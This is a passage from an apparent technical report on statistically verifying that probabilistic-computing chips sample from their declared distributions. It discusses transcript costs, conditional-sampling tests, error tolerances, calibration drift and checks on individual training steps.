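A complete transcript of one Z1 running at a million sweeps per second grows by 34 gigabytes per second. Extropic attributes the chip's density to storing and processing information in place, without the long-range communication that ordinary processors need. Exporting every state would bring that communication back. Based on the energy estimates of Amico and colleagues, it would also raise the chip's power use from about 2 milliwatts to about 460. All the data would also have to pass through a serial interface. The 16-chip accelerator card that Extropic plans to sell would produce 540 gigabytes per second.

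The verifier can instead record short windows at random times. If an operator runs the wrong program one per cent of the time, at least one of 500 windows will record it with probability 0.993. 500 windows of 2,500 sweeps each take up 42 gigabytes. But nobody can store the full transcript, so the verifier can't choose the windows afterwards, and the operator learns of each window by the time it begins. The interface must also keep up with the chip during the window, or the chip must slow down.

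Ordinary readouts avoid part of this problem because each one already contains half a sweep of transcript. A sweep ends by updating the white p-bits with probabilities set by the black ones, which then keep their values until the next sweep. A full readout at the end of a sweep therefore contains the outcomes of the last 134,784 updates and all the neighbour values needed to compute their probabilities. With 2,500 of these readouts, the verifier can test every white p-bit for an error of 0.05. Stopping some runs half a sweep early lets it test the black ones too. Operators who export full readouts anyway can commit to them first and let the verifier choose afterwards what to check.

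These readouts provide no evidence about the earlier sweeps, because the white p-bits would still pass if the black ones had been stuck at the same values all day.

### Errors that leave the averages correct

A p-bit that updates too soon after its last update tends to repeat its previous value. A fair p-bit with this fault still outputs 1 half the time, so T stays centred on zero. To find the fault, the verifier multiplies each difference xₜ − pₜ by the same p-bit's previous difference and adds up the products. For fair p-bits, a correlation of 0.1 between successive values puts this sum about five standard deviations from zero after 2,500 pairs, and a correlation of 0.01 does so after 250,000.

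The pairs must come from consecutive sweeps at working speed. With a relaxation time of 100 nanoseconds, the correlation is strong at the top clock rate but falls below 0.0001 if the p-bit updates only once every microsecond. Slowing the clock so that the interface can keep up therefore removes the fault the verifier is looking for. Recording one p-bit and its 16 neighbours would need only 17 bits per sweep, or about 2 megabytes per second at a million sweeps per second. The current Z1 isn't built for such selective reading. Amico and colleagues explain that it reads across each core and has to include some p-bits that the program doesn't use. They expect to reduce this overhead in the next revision.

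Errors in different p-bits can also be correlated. P-bits of one colour update at the same moment, and their outcomes should be independent once their neighbours' values are fixed, but a flicker in the supply voltage might push many of them the same way. Adding up the differences across one colour at each update makes such a correlation easy to detect, because a correlation of 0.0001 between every pair multiplies the variance of the total by about 14.

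A fault in a single pair is harder to find because the Z1 has 18 billion same-colour pairs of p-bits, and the correlations in about ten thousand of them would exceed five standard deviations by chance. With a threshold of seven standard deviations, finding a correlation of 0.1 takes 4,900 updates. All of these tests miss faults that involve three p-bits, such as one p-bit that outputs 1 exactly when two others differ. The verifier would have to check about 8 × 10¹⁴ triples to rule them out.

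### Clamping as conditional sampling

Clamping lets the verifier look for such faults more directly. Suppose a wiring error makes the third p-bit depend on the first two in this way. If the verifier clamps the first two at 0 and redraws the third ten times, the third comes out 0 every time. A fair p-bit would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving ten 0s in a row.

In testing theory, this kind of access is called conditional sampling. Blanca and colleagues distinguish two forms, both of which a chip with clamping can provide. A coordinate oracle fixes every variable except one and redraws that one. A subcube oracle fixes any chosen set of variables and samples the rest. *Monotonicity Testing of High-Dimensional Distributions with Subcube Conditioning* (2025) notes that people who test sampling software can also often implement a subcube oracle.

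In a coordinate query, one update of the free p-bit is already a draw from its conditional distribution, so the chip doesn't need to mix. A subcube query leaves several p-bits free, and because they influence one another, the chip needs many sweeps to mix.

### From local errors to a global guarantee

The verifier wants to know how far the chip's joint distribution Q is from the declared distribution P, but coordinate queries measure only one p-bit at a time. A property of P called approximate tensorization of entropy connects the two. P has this property with constant C if, for every distribution Q,

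D(Q‖P) ≤ C Σᵢ E[D(Qᵢ(·|x) ‖ Pᵢ(·|x))].

D is the KL divergence, x is the values of all the other p-bits in an output of the chip, and Qᵢ and Pᵢ are the actual and declared distributions of p-bit i given x. E averages over outputs. So the global divergence is at most C times the sum of the local ones, and C is 1 if the declared p-bits are independent.

Blanca and colleagues prove that when P has this property with a moderate C, and no declared conditional probability is extremely small, a verifier can test any distribution Q with about n/ε coordinate queries plus ordinary samples, where n is the number of p-bits and ε is the KL divergence to detect. They also prove that no test of this kind can do much better in general.

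The test takes an ordinary output, picks a p-bit at random, clamps all the others at their values in that output, and redraws the chosen p-bit. If the global divergence is at least ε, the average local divergence is at least ε/(Cn). That average could come from a tiny error everywhere or a large error only in rare circumstances. The test therefore starts with a few clamped states and many redraws of each, and each later round doubles the number of states and halves the redraws per state. Each round uses about the same total number of redraws, and the number of rounds grows only logarithmically.

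To detect a total variation distance of 0.1, the verifier sets ε to 0.02, because the KL divergence is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. For a full Z1, n/ε is then 13.5 million, before constants and logarithmic factors. This is a tiny fraction of what the general closed-box test requires.

Clamping is slow, however. Amico and colleagues consider it about as demanding as loading new couplings, which they recommend doing no more than about once a second. At that rate, clamping 13.5 million different states would take five months. They estimate that rewriting the whole chip that many times would use only about 560 joules, so energy isn't the obstacle. The verifier could save time by clamping all the white p-bits and letting the black ones redraw together, which gives 134,784 conditional draws per update. But this method leaves the other black p-bits free, so it could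 miss a fault that links p-bits of the same colour. The draws also share one clamped state, whereas the theorem assumes states chosen independently.

Gay, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sampling and Identity-Testing Without Approximate Tensorization of Entropy* that the method works with random pairs of an output and a p-bit, so the verifier doesn't have to choose the states. A transcript supplies such pairs, but on a large chip it almost never repeats a full state. Without clamping, the verifier can pool repeated draws only by assuming that nothing beyond a p-bit's 16 neighbours affects it.

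### How small the local errors must be

The inequality also shows how accurate the p-bits must be for a global guarantee. With C = 1, it guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.1 if the local divergences sum to at most 0.02. Divided evenly among 269,568 p-bits, that allows 7.4 × 10⁻⁸ each. A p-bit near 0.5 whose probability is off by δ has a divergence of about 2δ², so δ can be at most 0.0002.

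This bound isn't overly cautious, because if all the p-bits are independent and each is off by that amount, the joint distribution is about 0.08 away from the declared one. Confirming such accuracy for one p-bit at five standard deviations takes about 170 million updates. To check only whether the chip as a whole has errors of this size, the verifier can add up T² over all the p-bits, which takes about 92,000 sweeps. At a million sweeps per second, they take about a tenth of a second and produce 3 gigabytes of transcript.

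Couplings make the requirement stricter. Blanca and colleagues cite a bound of 1/(bδ²) on C for distributions that meet a version of Dobrushin's condition, where b is the smallest conditional probability of any value and δ measures how far the couplings are below the condition's limit. For a Z1 program without biases and with couplings of at most 0.05, b is 0.17 and δ is 0.20, so C is at most about 148. The permitted local error shrinks by a factor of the square root of C, to about 0.000016. The true C may be much smaller, but the verifier can rely only on a proven bound.

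For Ising models with at most d neighbours per spin, C is also guaranteed to be constant if (d − 1) tanh β is below 1, where β is the largest coupling. With 16 neighbours, this allows couplings up to 0.067. Blanca and colleagues prove that, unless RP = NP, no efficient test exists, even with coordinate queries, for general graphs with large enough d when all the couplings are equal, negative and stronger than this threshold. The hard graphs can't be two-colourable like the Z1's, because flipping the spins of one colour would then make all the couplings positive, and ordinary computers can handle that case efficiently.

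### When every local check passes

Approximate tensorization fails with any useful C when the distribution has separate modes. Gay and colleagues give the example of a mixture in which each bit is 1 with probability 0.9 half the time and with probability 0.1 the other half. Suppose a large chip is in the first case 90 per cent of the time instead of 50. The joint distribution is then off by about 0.4, but no local check can find the error, because the other p-bits are mostly ones or mostly zeros, which reveals which case applies, and the remaining p-bit is then 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.1, just as declared.

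To solve this, they add a test of the proportions. The verifier sorts ordinary outputs by the component they probably came from and compares the counts with the declared weights. For k components, this requires on the order of √k/ε more samples, times a factor that grows slowly as the rarest component gets rarer. The verifier must know the components, so a mode missing from its description of the distribution is still a problem.

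Subcube queries let the verifier find wrong proportions without a list of components. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two joint distributions equals the sum of the average divergences of the first p-bit alone, the second given the first, the third given the first two, and so on, with no constant C. In the mixture, the first p-bit should average 0.5 but averages 0.82, so the verifier can see the error before clamping anything.

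With this method, Blanca and colleagues again need about n/ε queries. But the verifier must be able to compute each p-bit's declared probability when only some of the others are fixed, which means summing over all possible values of the rest. This is easy for networks without loops and for mixtures of independent bits, but may be infeasible for a strongly coupled Z1 program. If honest hardware may be slightly wrong, a verifier would want to measure how large the divergence is, which is harder. Their method for that needs on the order of n⁴/ε⁴ queries, and for a Z1, n⁴ alone is 5 × 10²¹.

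### Results on real samplers

Researchers have used conditional sampling to find faults in software. Engineers use programs called constrained samplers to draw random solutions of a logical formula, each with a probability proportional to a given weight. Fast samplers often have no proof that they sample correctly. In 2019, Chakraborty and Meel published Barbarik, which tests samplers that should give every solution the same probability. *On Testing of Samplers* (Meel, Pote and Chakraborty, 2020) extended the test to arbitrary weights as Barbarik2.

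Barbarik2 draws one solution from the program under test and another from a slow sampler that the verifier trusts. It then alters the formula so that only these two solutions remain, runs the program many times, and compares how often each comes up with the ratio set by their weights. Suppose a program should sample uniformly but never produces half of the solutions. The trusted sampler picks one of the missing solutions half the time. If the program still never returns that solution when only two remain, a few rounds are enough to detect the fault.

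Meel and colleagues tried Barbarik2 on 72 formulas. It accepted wUniGen, a sampler with a proof of accuracy, on all 35 formulas it could handle. It rejected two samplers without such a proof, wQuicksampler on 68 of the 72 formulas and wSTS on 62. The test had to reject only samplers at a total variation distance of 0.8 or more from the target distribution, so acceptance at these settings doesn't show that a sampler is accurate.

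The number of samples Barbarik2 may need grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights, which can be exponential in the number of variables. *On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (Pote and Meel, 2023) removes this dependence with Barbarik3, which groups solutions whose probabilities lie within a factor of two of each other, checks how often each group comes up, and compares pairs only within a group. The number of samples then grows linearly with the number of variables. In the paper's experiments, Barbarik3 needed a tenth as many samples as Barbarik2 for wUnigen3, and at most 1/450 as many for wSTS.

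This approach doesn't transfer well to p-bits. Clamping fixes p-bits individually, so it can't restrict a chip to two distant states, such as all up and all down. An operator could add couplings strong enough to suppress every other state, but the chip would then almost never switch between the two, because it would have to pass through the suppressed states.

CubeProbe, the tester in *Testing Self-Reducible Samplers* (2023), is closer to what a chip can do. It uses subcube queries and requires that fixing a variable leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. Ising models meet this requirement because a clamped p-bit just adds to its neighbours' biases. The paper tests CubeProbe on programs that put items in random order subject to constraints. CubeProbe needs on the order of n² samples, or 7 × 10¹⁰ for a full Z1.

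*Instance Dependent Testing of Samplers using Interval Conditioning* (Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) introduces Lachesis, a much faster tester for samplers that output whole numbers. Lachesis estimates the probability of a particular number x by restricting the output to an interval. Starting from the full range, it draws a value, shrinks the interval around x until the drawn value lies at its edge, and repeats until only x is left. The average number of draws before the one that reaches x is −ln P(x), which is about 4.6 for a number with probability 0.01. Lachesis then compares its estimates with the declared probabilities.

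Bhattacharyya and colleagues altered constants in standard programs for generating binomial and Poisson random numbers. In their published results, Lachesis rejected every faulty version and accepted the correct ones, including two Poisson versions with harmless changes. Lachesis needed about 50,000 queries for a correct binomial program and 6 to 10 million for most of the faulty ones. On binomial samplers, it was on average more than 1,000 times faster than CubeProbe.

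It needs access to the program's code, because it restricts the output by restricting the random number that the program uses to compute the output. A p-bit has no such number to restrict. Clamping p-bits can limit their output to some intervals, but not to arbitrary ones. For example, if eight p-bits encode a number from 0 to 255, clamping the first two at 0 and 1 limits the number to between 64 and 127.

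### Whether a clamped chip behaves like a free one

All these tests assume that a restricted sampler draws from the same distribution as the unrestricted one, limited to the permitted outputs. Meel and colleagues call this subquery consistency and say nobody knows how to test for it. Without this assumption, a good sampler still passes Barbarik2, but a bad one might also pass if it samples more accurately when restricted.

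An honest chip could violate the assumption for physical reasons. If three p-bits err together because they share a noisy supply line, clamping two of them stops them from switching, which may remove the disturbance and make the third appear error-free. The verifier therefore still needs transcripts of unclamped runs to look for such correlations.

A dishonest operator might try to recognise tests and behave correctly only during them. Barbarik2 makes this harder by randomising how it alters the formula. On the Z1, tests can resemble ordinary work, because Amico and colleagues build programs from steps that clamp some p-bits as inputs and read others as outputs. The verifier can test each step with inputs taken from real runs. If it uses other inputs, it can underestimate the average error by a factor of up to the largest ratio of an input's frequency in the program to its frequency in the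 test. For example, if the test samples uniformly from the 16 combinations of four input bits and the program uses one combination half the time, that factor is eight.

Partly clamped chips also have to mix, though clamping sometimes speeds this up. In the four-p-bit ring with couplings of 2, holding one p-bit at +1 removes the all-down valley, and the others settle in about ten sweeps instead of thousands. But Amico and colleagues warn that the mixing time of a clamped step grows as training makes its distribution sharper. For mixtures of a few well-behaved components, Gay and colleagues prove that starting the runs from genuine samples avoids slow mixing, because the starting states already represent the components in roughly the right proportions. The verifier would need a trusted source of those samples.

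The transcript and the clamped results both come from the operator's machine. An operator with a GPU and a pseudorandom generator could therefore simulate the declared update rule and submit the results as the chip's. These results would pass every test of single updates, because every simulated update follows the rule.

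## How accurate real chips are and how much deviation a test must accept

No physical p-bit follows its rule exactly, so with enough samples, a test that accepts no deviation would reject every honest chip. The verifier has to know how large an honest chip's errors are before choosing a threshold. Published measurements give only a rough idea, because most cover just a few variables and several measure something other than the distribution.

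### The error of one p-bit

Extropic has published the clearest accuracy figure, for its X0 test chip. After calibration, the typical error in a p-bit's probability is about 0.05, so a p-bit set to 0.50 may output 1 with probability 0.45 or 0.55. Verdon and colleagues calibrate each p-bit before its first use because the same control voltage gives different probabilities on different p-bits. They test voltages using Bayesian optimisation, a search method that chooses each new trial based on the results so far. A user can then request a probability, and the software sets the matching voltage.

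Errors of that size add up across p-bits. If eight independent p-bits are declared fair and each is off by 0.05, the total variation distance between their joint distribution and the declared one is 0.11. The distance grows to 0.38 for 100 p-bits and 0.89 for 1,000. An accuracy of about 0.0002 per p-bit, 250 times better than 0.05, would guarantee a distance of at most 0.1 on a full Z1. The Z1's real accuracy is still unknown.

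In the eight-spin ring experiment, Verdon and colleagues used software to correct 20,000 samples from a calibrated X0 p-bit, but their paper doesn't state how far the results were from the exact distribution. The couplings existed only in the software, so the experiment tested whether a p-bit is a good enough source of random bits, not whether connected p-bits sample correctly. The paper also gives a distance of 0.052 for an eight-spin ring, but that figure comes from a simulation and is not evidence about X0.

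### The distance an honest sampler shows

Even a perfect sampler's observed frequencies miss the declared probabilities by chance. In n samples, a state with a small probability p turns up about np times, with a standard deviation of about √(np). The average size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. Adding up these errors for N equally likely states and halving the sum gives an expected distance of

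½ √(2N/(πn)).

For 256 states and 20,000 samples, this is 0.045 and varies by only about 0.002 between experiments. A less even distribution gives a smaller value, so the formula is an approximate upper limit. Importance weighting raises the value, because a few heavily weighted samples then dominate the averages.

The simulated ring used 6,000 runs, for which the limit is 0.082. Noise alone would produce the reported 0.052 if the probability were spread evenly over about 100 of the 256 states, so the figure is not evidence of an error in the simulated sampler.

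Subtracting the expected noise from a measured distance doesn't give the true distance. If every state's probability is 10 per cent too high or too low, the true distance is 0.05. With 20,000 samples, the measured distance would be about 0.062 and the expected noise 0.045, so subtracting would give only 0.017. Reducing the noise to 0.01 takes about 410,000 samples.

*Bayesian inference with a polymer probabilistic computer* (2026) uses a better way to judge a result, comparing the KL divergence of the hardware's output after 10,000 sweeps with the range that would contain 95 per cent of runs on ideal p-bits. For nine new test readings, the experimenters recorded this range before running the hardware, so they couldn't adjust the standard to fit the result.

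### Results that test something easier

*Quantum-Driven Neuromorphic Computing for Million-Qubit-Scale Workloads* (Ivanov, Rahmeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a KL divergence below 1 per cent for four units of Apollo-RC1, a test chip from the Liechtenstein company Dynex. The program presented as representative returns the state 0101 practically every time, so the low figure does not establish that Apollo-RC1 is more accurate than X0. Four wires stuck at 0, 1, 0 and 1 could pass the same test. If the declared probability of 0101 were 0.995, their KL divergence would be only 0.005. Another example, with 1,000 measurements, has two fixed units and two fair ones, with no couplings between them. Neither example shows whether one unit influences another by the right amount.

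Ivanov and colleagues tested the chip's noise source much more thoroughly. The average bias of its bits was −0.0005 percentage points, with an uncertainty of 0.0032. But these tests don't cover the rest of the p-bit circuit, which must add up the neighbours' signals and turn the sum into the right probability.

Coles gives a pixel error near 0.06 for Normal Computing's CN101. Six chips together generated pictures with a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel photographs, and Normal Computing compared the pictures with a reference computed in floating-point arithmetic. The error is about 15 of the usual 255 brightness levels if brightness runs from 0 to 1, or about 8 levels if it runs from −1 to 1. The model applies a ten-layer network ten times, so the figure includes any error that builds up over a hundred layers.

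A small pixel error is good evidence that the chips carried out the intended calculation for those pictures, but it doesn't show that they would produce different kinds of pictures in the right proportions. Coles calls the results small-scale. Averaging the outputs of six chips would reduce independent random errors by a factor of about 2.4, but not errors that all six share.

The continuous-state machine from October 2026 has the largest sample count. Chao and colleagues recorded 8 million pairs of numbers in 800 runs of a program that searches for pairs with a given product. The product was within 2.5 per cent of the target in 91.59 per cent of the pairs. They also divided the curve of solutions into segments, and the average run visited 99.49 per cent of them. These figures measure how well the machine finds solutions, and it could achieve both while returning some solutions a hundred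 times too often. The machine also lowered its temperature during each run, so its outputs didn't come from a single Boltzmann distribution.

Some devices haven't reached accuracy testing yet. Tohoku University's *Spintronics P-Computer Ready for Scale-up* announces the first magnetic p-bit built directly onto a silicon chip. The researchers confirmed that the p-bit's output fluctuates and that an input voltage controls its average.

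### Inferring the couplings a chip really has

A verifier can learn more by inverting the p-bit rule to estimate the biases and couplings that a chip actually realises. Suppose a p-bit has no bias and one neighbour. With a declared coupling of 0.5, it should agree with that neighbour 73.1 per cent of the time. If it agrees only 72 per cent of the time, the odds of agreement are 0.72/0.28, and half their natural logarithm gives a coupling of 0.47. For p-bits that are 1 about half the time, the standard error of such an estimate is about 1/√n after n independent observations, so 10,000 observations give a standard error of about 0.01.

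Vuffray, Coffrin and colleagues (2020), in *Programmable Quantum Annealers as Noisy Gibbs Samplers*, studied the distribution that D-Wave's machines sample from. A quantum annealer uses superconducting circuits to look for low-energy states of an Ising model, but it usually ends in a random state near the lowest energy, so it can also serve as a sampler. The group programmed eight qubits with 16 equal couplings and no biases. They fitted the samples with the most general distribution that eight two-valued variables can have, which takes 255 parameters. They repeated the fit on 50 independent sets of samples to see which parameters differed from zero by more than chance would explain.

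The output was well described using only parameters for single spins and pairs. It therefore fit an Ising model, which is the assumption that makes closed-box testing practical. The fitted model differed slightly from the programmed one. It also had small biases, and weak couplings between qubits that have no physical connection. A verifier who checked only the declared couplings would have missed these.

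Vuffray and colleagues trace the extra couplings to noise in the biases. The noise changes so fast that each sample comes from a slightly different model, and a mixture of Ising models can look like one model with additional couplings. For example, suppose three spins form a chain, both couplings are 0.5, and the biases of the two outer spins jump independently between +0.5 and −0.5. Their average bias is zero, but the correlation between the outer spins falls from 0.214 to 0.204, as if a coupling of about −0.01 joined them directly. Detecting the change at five standard deviations takes about 280,000 independent samples. This calculation doesn't depend on quantum hardware, so p-bits with noisy biases should show the same effect.

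The group then used 250 randomly chosen programs to measure how the realised parameters depend on the programmed ones. The realised parameters were mostly a simple scaling of the programmed ones, with a smaller contribution from products of neighbouring parameters. They suggest using this relationship for calibration. An operator could calculate which inputs produce the couplings it wants, and a verifier could use the same method to check whether the operator succeeded.

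### What it costs to accept a small error

If the verifier accepts small errors, the test has to distinguish a distribution within a distance ε₁ of the declared one from a distribution at least ε₂ away. This is called tolerant testing. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, worked out how many samples it takes. For N states, their method needs on the order of

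√N/ε₂² + N · max(ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)²)

samples. They also proved that no method can do much better, because the tolerance term can shrink by at most a factor of about log N. With ε₁ = 0, only the first term remains, and it is the √N/ε² of ordinary identity testing. If ε₁ is a fixed fraction of ε₂, the number of samples grows almost in proportion to N.

The table compares the two cases for ε₂ = 0.1, leaving out constant factors. The last column gives the largest tolerance that doesn't noticeably increase the number of samples.

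| P-bits | Samples with no tolerance | Samples with ε₁ = 0.05 | Tolerance at no extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,600 | 8,000 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 100,000 | 26 million | 0.001 |
| 50 | 3.4 × 10⁹ | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ | 0.00000003 |

At 50 million independent samples per second, the test of 50 p-bits takes about a minute without tolerance and 18 years with it.

The difference arises because counting matching samples no longer works. Suppose eight p-bits should give all 256 states with equal probability. One chip gives one state a probability 0.05 too high and makes all the others slightly too rare, so it is at distance 0.05 and should pass. On another chip, half the states are 20 per cent too likely and half are 20 per cent too unlikely, so it is at distance 0.1 and should fail. The first chip produces 16 times as many excess matches as the second, because the number of matches depends on the squares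 of the errors. A test that rejected chips with too many matches would therefore reject the first chip rather than the second. To separate acceptable chips from unacceptable ones, the verifier must estimate the errors of individual states, which takes almost as many samples as learning the whole distribution.

This makes a tolerance on the joint distribution impractical for large chips, but a tolerance on each p-bit adds little work. A p-bit has only two outcomes, and in the test of single updates the verifier already knows the declared probability of each.

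### Where to put the threshold

Suppose a contract allows each p-bit an error of up to 0.05, and the verifier wants to catch errors of 0.10. It tests 1,000 p-bits with 1,600 updates each, all with a declared probability near one half. As a worst case, 990 of them are off by exactly 0.05 and the other ten by 0.10. The measured error of each p-bit has a standard deviation of about 0.0125, which gives these expected results:

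| Rejection threshold | Acceptable p-bits rejected | Bad p-bits missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 157 | 0.01 |
| 0.075 | 23 | 0.2 |
| 0.0875 | 1 | 1.6 |

With a threshold of 0.075, the test classifies 97.7 per cent of p-bits correctly, but most rejections are still false alarms because acceptable p-bits far outnumber unacceptable ones. The right threshold depends on how much harm would come from rejecting an acceptable p-bit or accepting an unacceptable one. A customer might rerun a test after a false alarm, whereas a false accusation under a treaty could be serious. More data reduces both kinds of mistake, and with 10,000 updates per p-bit and the same threshold, both become very rare.

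More data doesn't help a test catch an error below its threshold. If an operator keeps a p-bit's error at 0.07, extra updates only make the p-bit more certain to pass. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, found the same problem in software that chains together language-model calls, document searches and other tools. Such software gives a different answer each time, so the verifier reruns a step several times and measures how far the reported answer is in meaning from each new one. The verifier accepts the reported answer if the median distance is below a threshold.

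A fixed threshold of 0.608 accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions. But it also accepted most false answers to the right question. Alimoğlu had a model write 29 confident answers of this kind, and the check accepted 26 after one rerun and 27 after five. Honest answers were typically 0.088 apart, but the threshold was about seven times as large because it had to allow for the most variable questions.

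Alimoğlu then set a separate threshold for each question, equal to the mean distance between the verifier's own reruns plus one standard deviation. With five reruns, this caught 19 of the 29 false answers and rejected none of the 15 honest ones. The best fixed threshold that also rejected no honest answers caught only nine. But with three reruns, the per-question thresholds rejected three of the 15 honest answers, because three reruns give a poor estimate of the spread.

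The equivalent for sampling hardware is a separate tolerance for each p-bit, based on that p-bit's measured error. A single tolerance for the whole chip has to fit its worst p-bit, so it lets the operator deviate more than necessary on all the others. But in Alimoğlu's rule, the verifier measures the spread itself. If the operator supplied the calibration data, it could exaggerate the errors to get a wider tolerance.

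### Drift, temperature and recalibration

An accuracy measured on one day may not hold on the next. Jwa, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-aware sampling and QPU-informed Monte Carlo with quantum annealers*, tried to make a D-Wave machine sample from a 19 × 19 Ising lattice at a chosen temperature. They adjusted the strength of the programmed couplings until the output matched, then took new samples at the same setting. The inverse temperature, which multiplies every bias and coupling, was 15.8 per cent too low on one group of qubits and 14.4 per cent too low on another. In two similar checks on a 36 × 36 lattice, it was off by only 2.05 and 0.07 per cent. They couldn't tell whether the larger errors came from drift, the choice of qubits or the reference calculation.

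An error of 15 per cent is large enough to matter. In the four-p-bit ring, it would reduce the couplings from 0.5 to 0.425 and move the distribution by 0.077. Jwa and colleagues also found that after they had matched the average energy, the spins still lined up across the lattice less than they should have. A verifier who recalibrates and tests using the average energy alone could miss this discrepancy.

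Heat could cause similar errors. In a simple model where the effective temperature is proportional to the chip's absolute temperature, warming a chip from 20 to 50 °C weakens every bias and coupling by about 9 per cent. That would move the ring's distribution by 0.047, just within a tolerance of 0.05. Ivanov and colleagues found no drift in Apollo-RC1's noise source between 0 and 85 °C, but this doesn't show that the probabilities of coupled units stay constant.

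Operators can recalibrate to compensate. D-Wave's machines normally correct their biases a few times an hour, though Vuffray and colleagues switched this off for their experiments. The polymer computer adjusts its p-bits continuously during a run. It tracks the input at which each p-bit gives 0 and 1 equally often, and how steeply the probabilities change around that input. In simulations, these adjustments introduced an error 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the divergence measured after 10,000 sweeps.

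Recalibration complicates testing, however. Samples from before and after a correction come from slightly different distributions, so the verifier has to know when each correction happened. Continuous tracking also makes the observed frequencies vary less than they would if the samples were independent, so a test that assumes independence will overestimate the noise. An operator could also load different couplings and call the change a correction. The verifier should therefore ask for a record of every calibration and use fresh samples to check some of the realised couplings.

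### Who sets the accepted error

The operator shouldn't set the tolerance alone, because it can benefit from a loose one. In the four-p-bit ring with couplings of 0.5, five sweeps bring an accurate chip within 0.043 of the Boltzmann distribution. With a tolerance of 0.05, an operator would still comply if it stopped there instead of running ten sweeps.

When the parties set the tolerance also matters. In Alimoğlu's protocol, the operator publishes fingerprints of the threshold and the output together, so it can't change either later. But it could have chosen the threshold after seeing the output. A customer or inspector can prevent this by writing the tolerance into the contract or treaty before the run.

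The accepted deviation should be based on measurements of chips that the verifier controls, taken at the temperatures and clock speeds used in practice and after months of operation. If a customer needs more accuracy than the chips can deliver when operated honestly, a stricter test won't help, and the customer needs different hardware or a digital correction of the samples.

For a large chip, the practical choice is to set limits on the biases, the couplings and the correlations between successive draws, since the verifier can measure them all. These limits don't guarantee an accurate joint distribution, because small errors add up across the chip.

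## Checking a training or inference run

Customers usually want a trained model or its outputs, and both come from long computations in which a chip and an ordinary computer take turns. The verifier can replay the ordinary computer's part exactly, but has to test the chip's part statistically.

### One training step

To train a Boltzmann machine, the operator adjusts its biases and couplings until its samples resemble the training data. The usual method is contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton published in 2002. Amico and colleagues consider it well suited to their hardware because it needs very little computation besides the sampling. In each step, the coupling between p-bits i and j changes by

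ΔJᵢⱼ = η(Dᵢⱼ − Mᵢⱼ).

Dᵢⱼ is the average of sᵢsⱼ in the training data, Mᵢⱼ is its average in samples from the current model, and η is a small number called the learning rate. If two p-bits agree more often in the data than in the model, their coupling increases. The biases change by the same rule, with sᵢ in place of sᵢsⱼ.

If A and B agree in 80 per cent of the training examples for the four-p-bit ring with couplings of 0.5, then D is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while the ring's Boltzmann distribution gives M = 0.536. With a learning rate of 0.1, the coupling rises from 0.5 to 0.5064. But the chip can only estimate M. With 1,000 independent readouts, the estimate has a standard error of 0.027, so one honest run might estimate M at 0.51 and raise the coupling to 0.509, while another estimates it at 0.56 and raises the coupling to 0.504.

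If the operator logs the readouts, the verifier can recompute M, the difference and the new coupling, apart from rounding. It can also recompute D from the declared training examples. These checks don't show whether the readouts came from the right distribution.

Hidden p-bits complicate the data term, D, because the training data don't include values for them. The operator clamps the visible p-bits to a training example and lets the hidden ones sample, so D depends on the chip too. But if no two hidden p-bits are connected, the verifier can compute D without samples, because the tanh formula for a p-bit with fixed neighbours gives each hidden p-bit's average.

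The log is a manageable size. A thousand readouts of a full Z1 take up 34 megabytes. If the operator loads new couplings once a second, the fastest rate that Amico and colleagues recommend, and logs a thousand readouts each time, a day of training produces about 2.9 terabytes.

The declaration for each step should include the number of sweeps and the starting states. If the chip stops before it has mixed, the update is biased, so Amico and colleagues recommend adding a penalty to the training objective that bounds the mixing time. The penalty changes the update, so the operator has to declare it too.

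### Why the verifier can't compare final weights

Small differences between honest runs carry over into later steps, because the next samples come from slightly different models. The data partly correct these differences. If a coupling gets too strong, M rises above D and the next updates weaken it. If only the coupling between A and B were trained, two honest runs would end up with values about 0.01 apart, and a verifier could allow for that.

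This simple solution fails when the model has hidden p-bits. Reversing the sign of a hidden p-bit's bias and of all its couplings leaves the distribution of the visible p-bits unchanged, so a model with 100 hidden p-bits has 2¹⁰⁰ equivalent sets of parameters. If training starts with all the couplings at zero, sampling noise determines which signs emerge. One honest run may give a coupling of 0.8 and another −0.8, a difference larger than any reasonable tolerance.

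The verifier therefore has to check individual steps. It loads the parameters that the operator recorded before a step, tests the samples against them, and recomputes the update. It starts the next step from the operator's recorded parameters too, so differences don't build up. It can't simply rerun even two steps in a row, because new samples in the first would change the model used in the second.

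Some operators may avoid the problem by training in simulation. In *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent*, Whitelam (2025) trains a simulated thermodynamic computer to recognise handwritten digits and intends to use hardware only to run the finished model. An ordinary neural network supplies target values for the machine's 74 fluctuating units. Whitelam constructs an idealised path for the units to reach those values, then adjusts the couplings to make that path as probable as possible. Because the path contains no noise, a verifier could repeat the whole training run on ordinary computers.

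The same mathematics helps to check the hardware afterwards. In Whitelam's model, a unit moves in a short time Δt by

Δx = −μ(∂V/∂x)Δt + √(2μk_BTΔt) · ξ,

where V is the programmed energy, μ sets the speed, k_BT is the thermal energy, and ξ is a random number from a normal distribution with variance 1. If the operator logs the path closely enough, the verifier can solve for every ξ. Over 200 time steps, 74 units give 14,800 such numbers. Their squares should add up to about 14,800, with a standard deviation of 172. If the noise power is five per cent too high, the sum is about 15,540, more than four standard deviations above that.

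### Comparing the averages with new samples

For a step of contrastive divergence on a chip, the verifier can check M by drawing its own samples at the same parameters, usually in a simulation. For each bias and coupling, it subtracts its average from the operator's and divides the difference by its standard error. The result, z, is usually between −2 and 2 in an honest run.

A single z value reveals only large errors, but a big model has many z values that can be combined. If a million of them are independent, their squares add up to about 1,000,000 in an honest run, with a standard deviation of 1,414. If a fault shifts every average by δ standard errors, the sum grows by 1,000,000 × δ², which reaches five standard deviations when δ is 0.084. When both sides use 1,000 readouts, this corresponds to an error of about 0.004 in each average. Chance alone makes a typical average differ between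 the two sides by up to ten times as much, so no single parameter would look suspicious.

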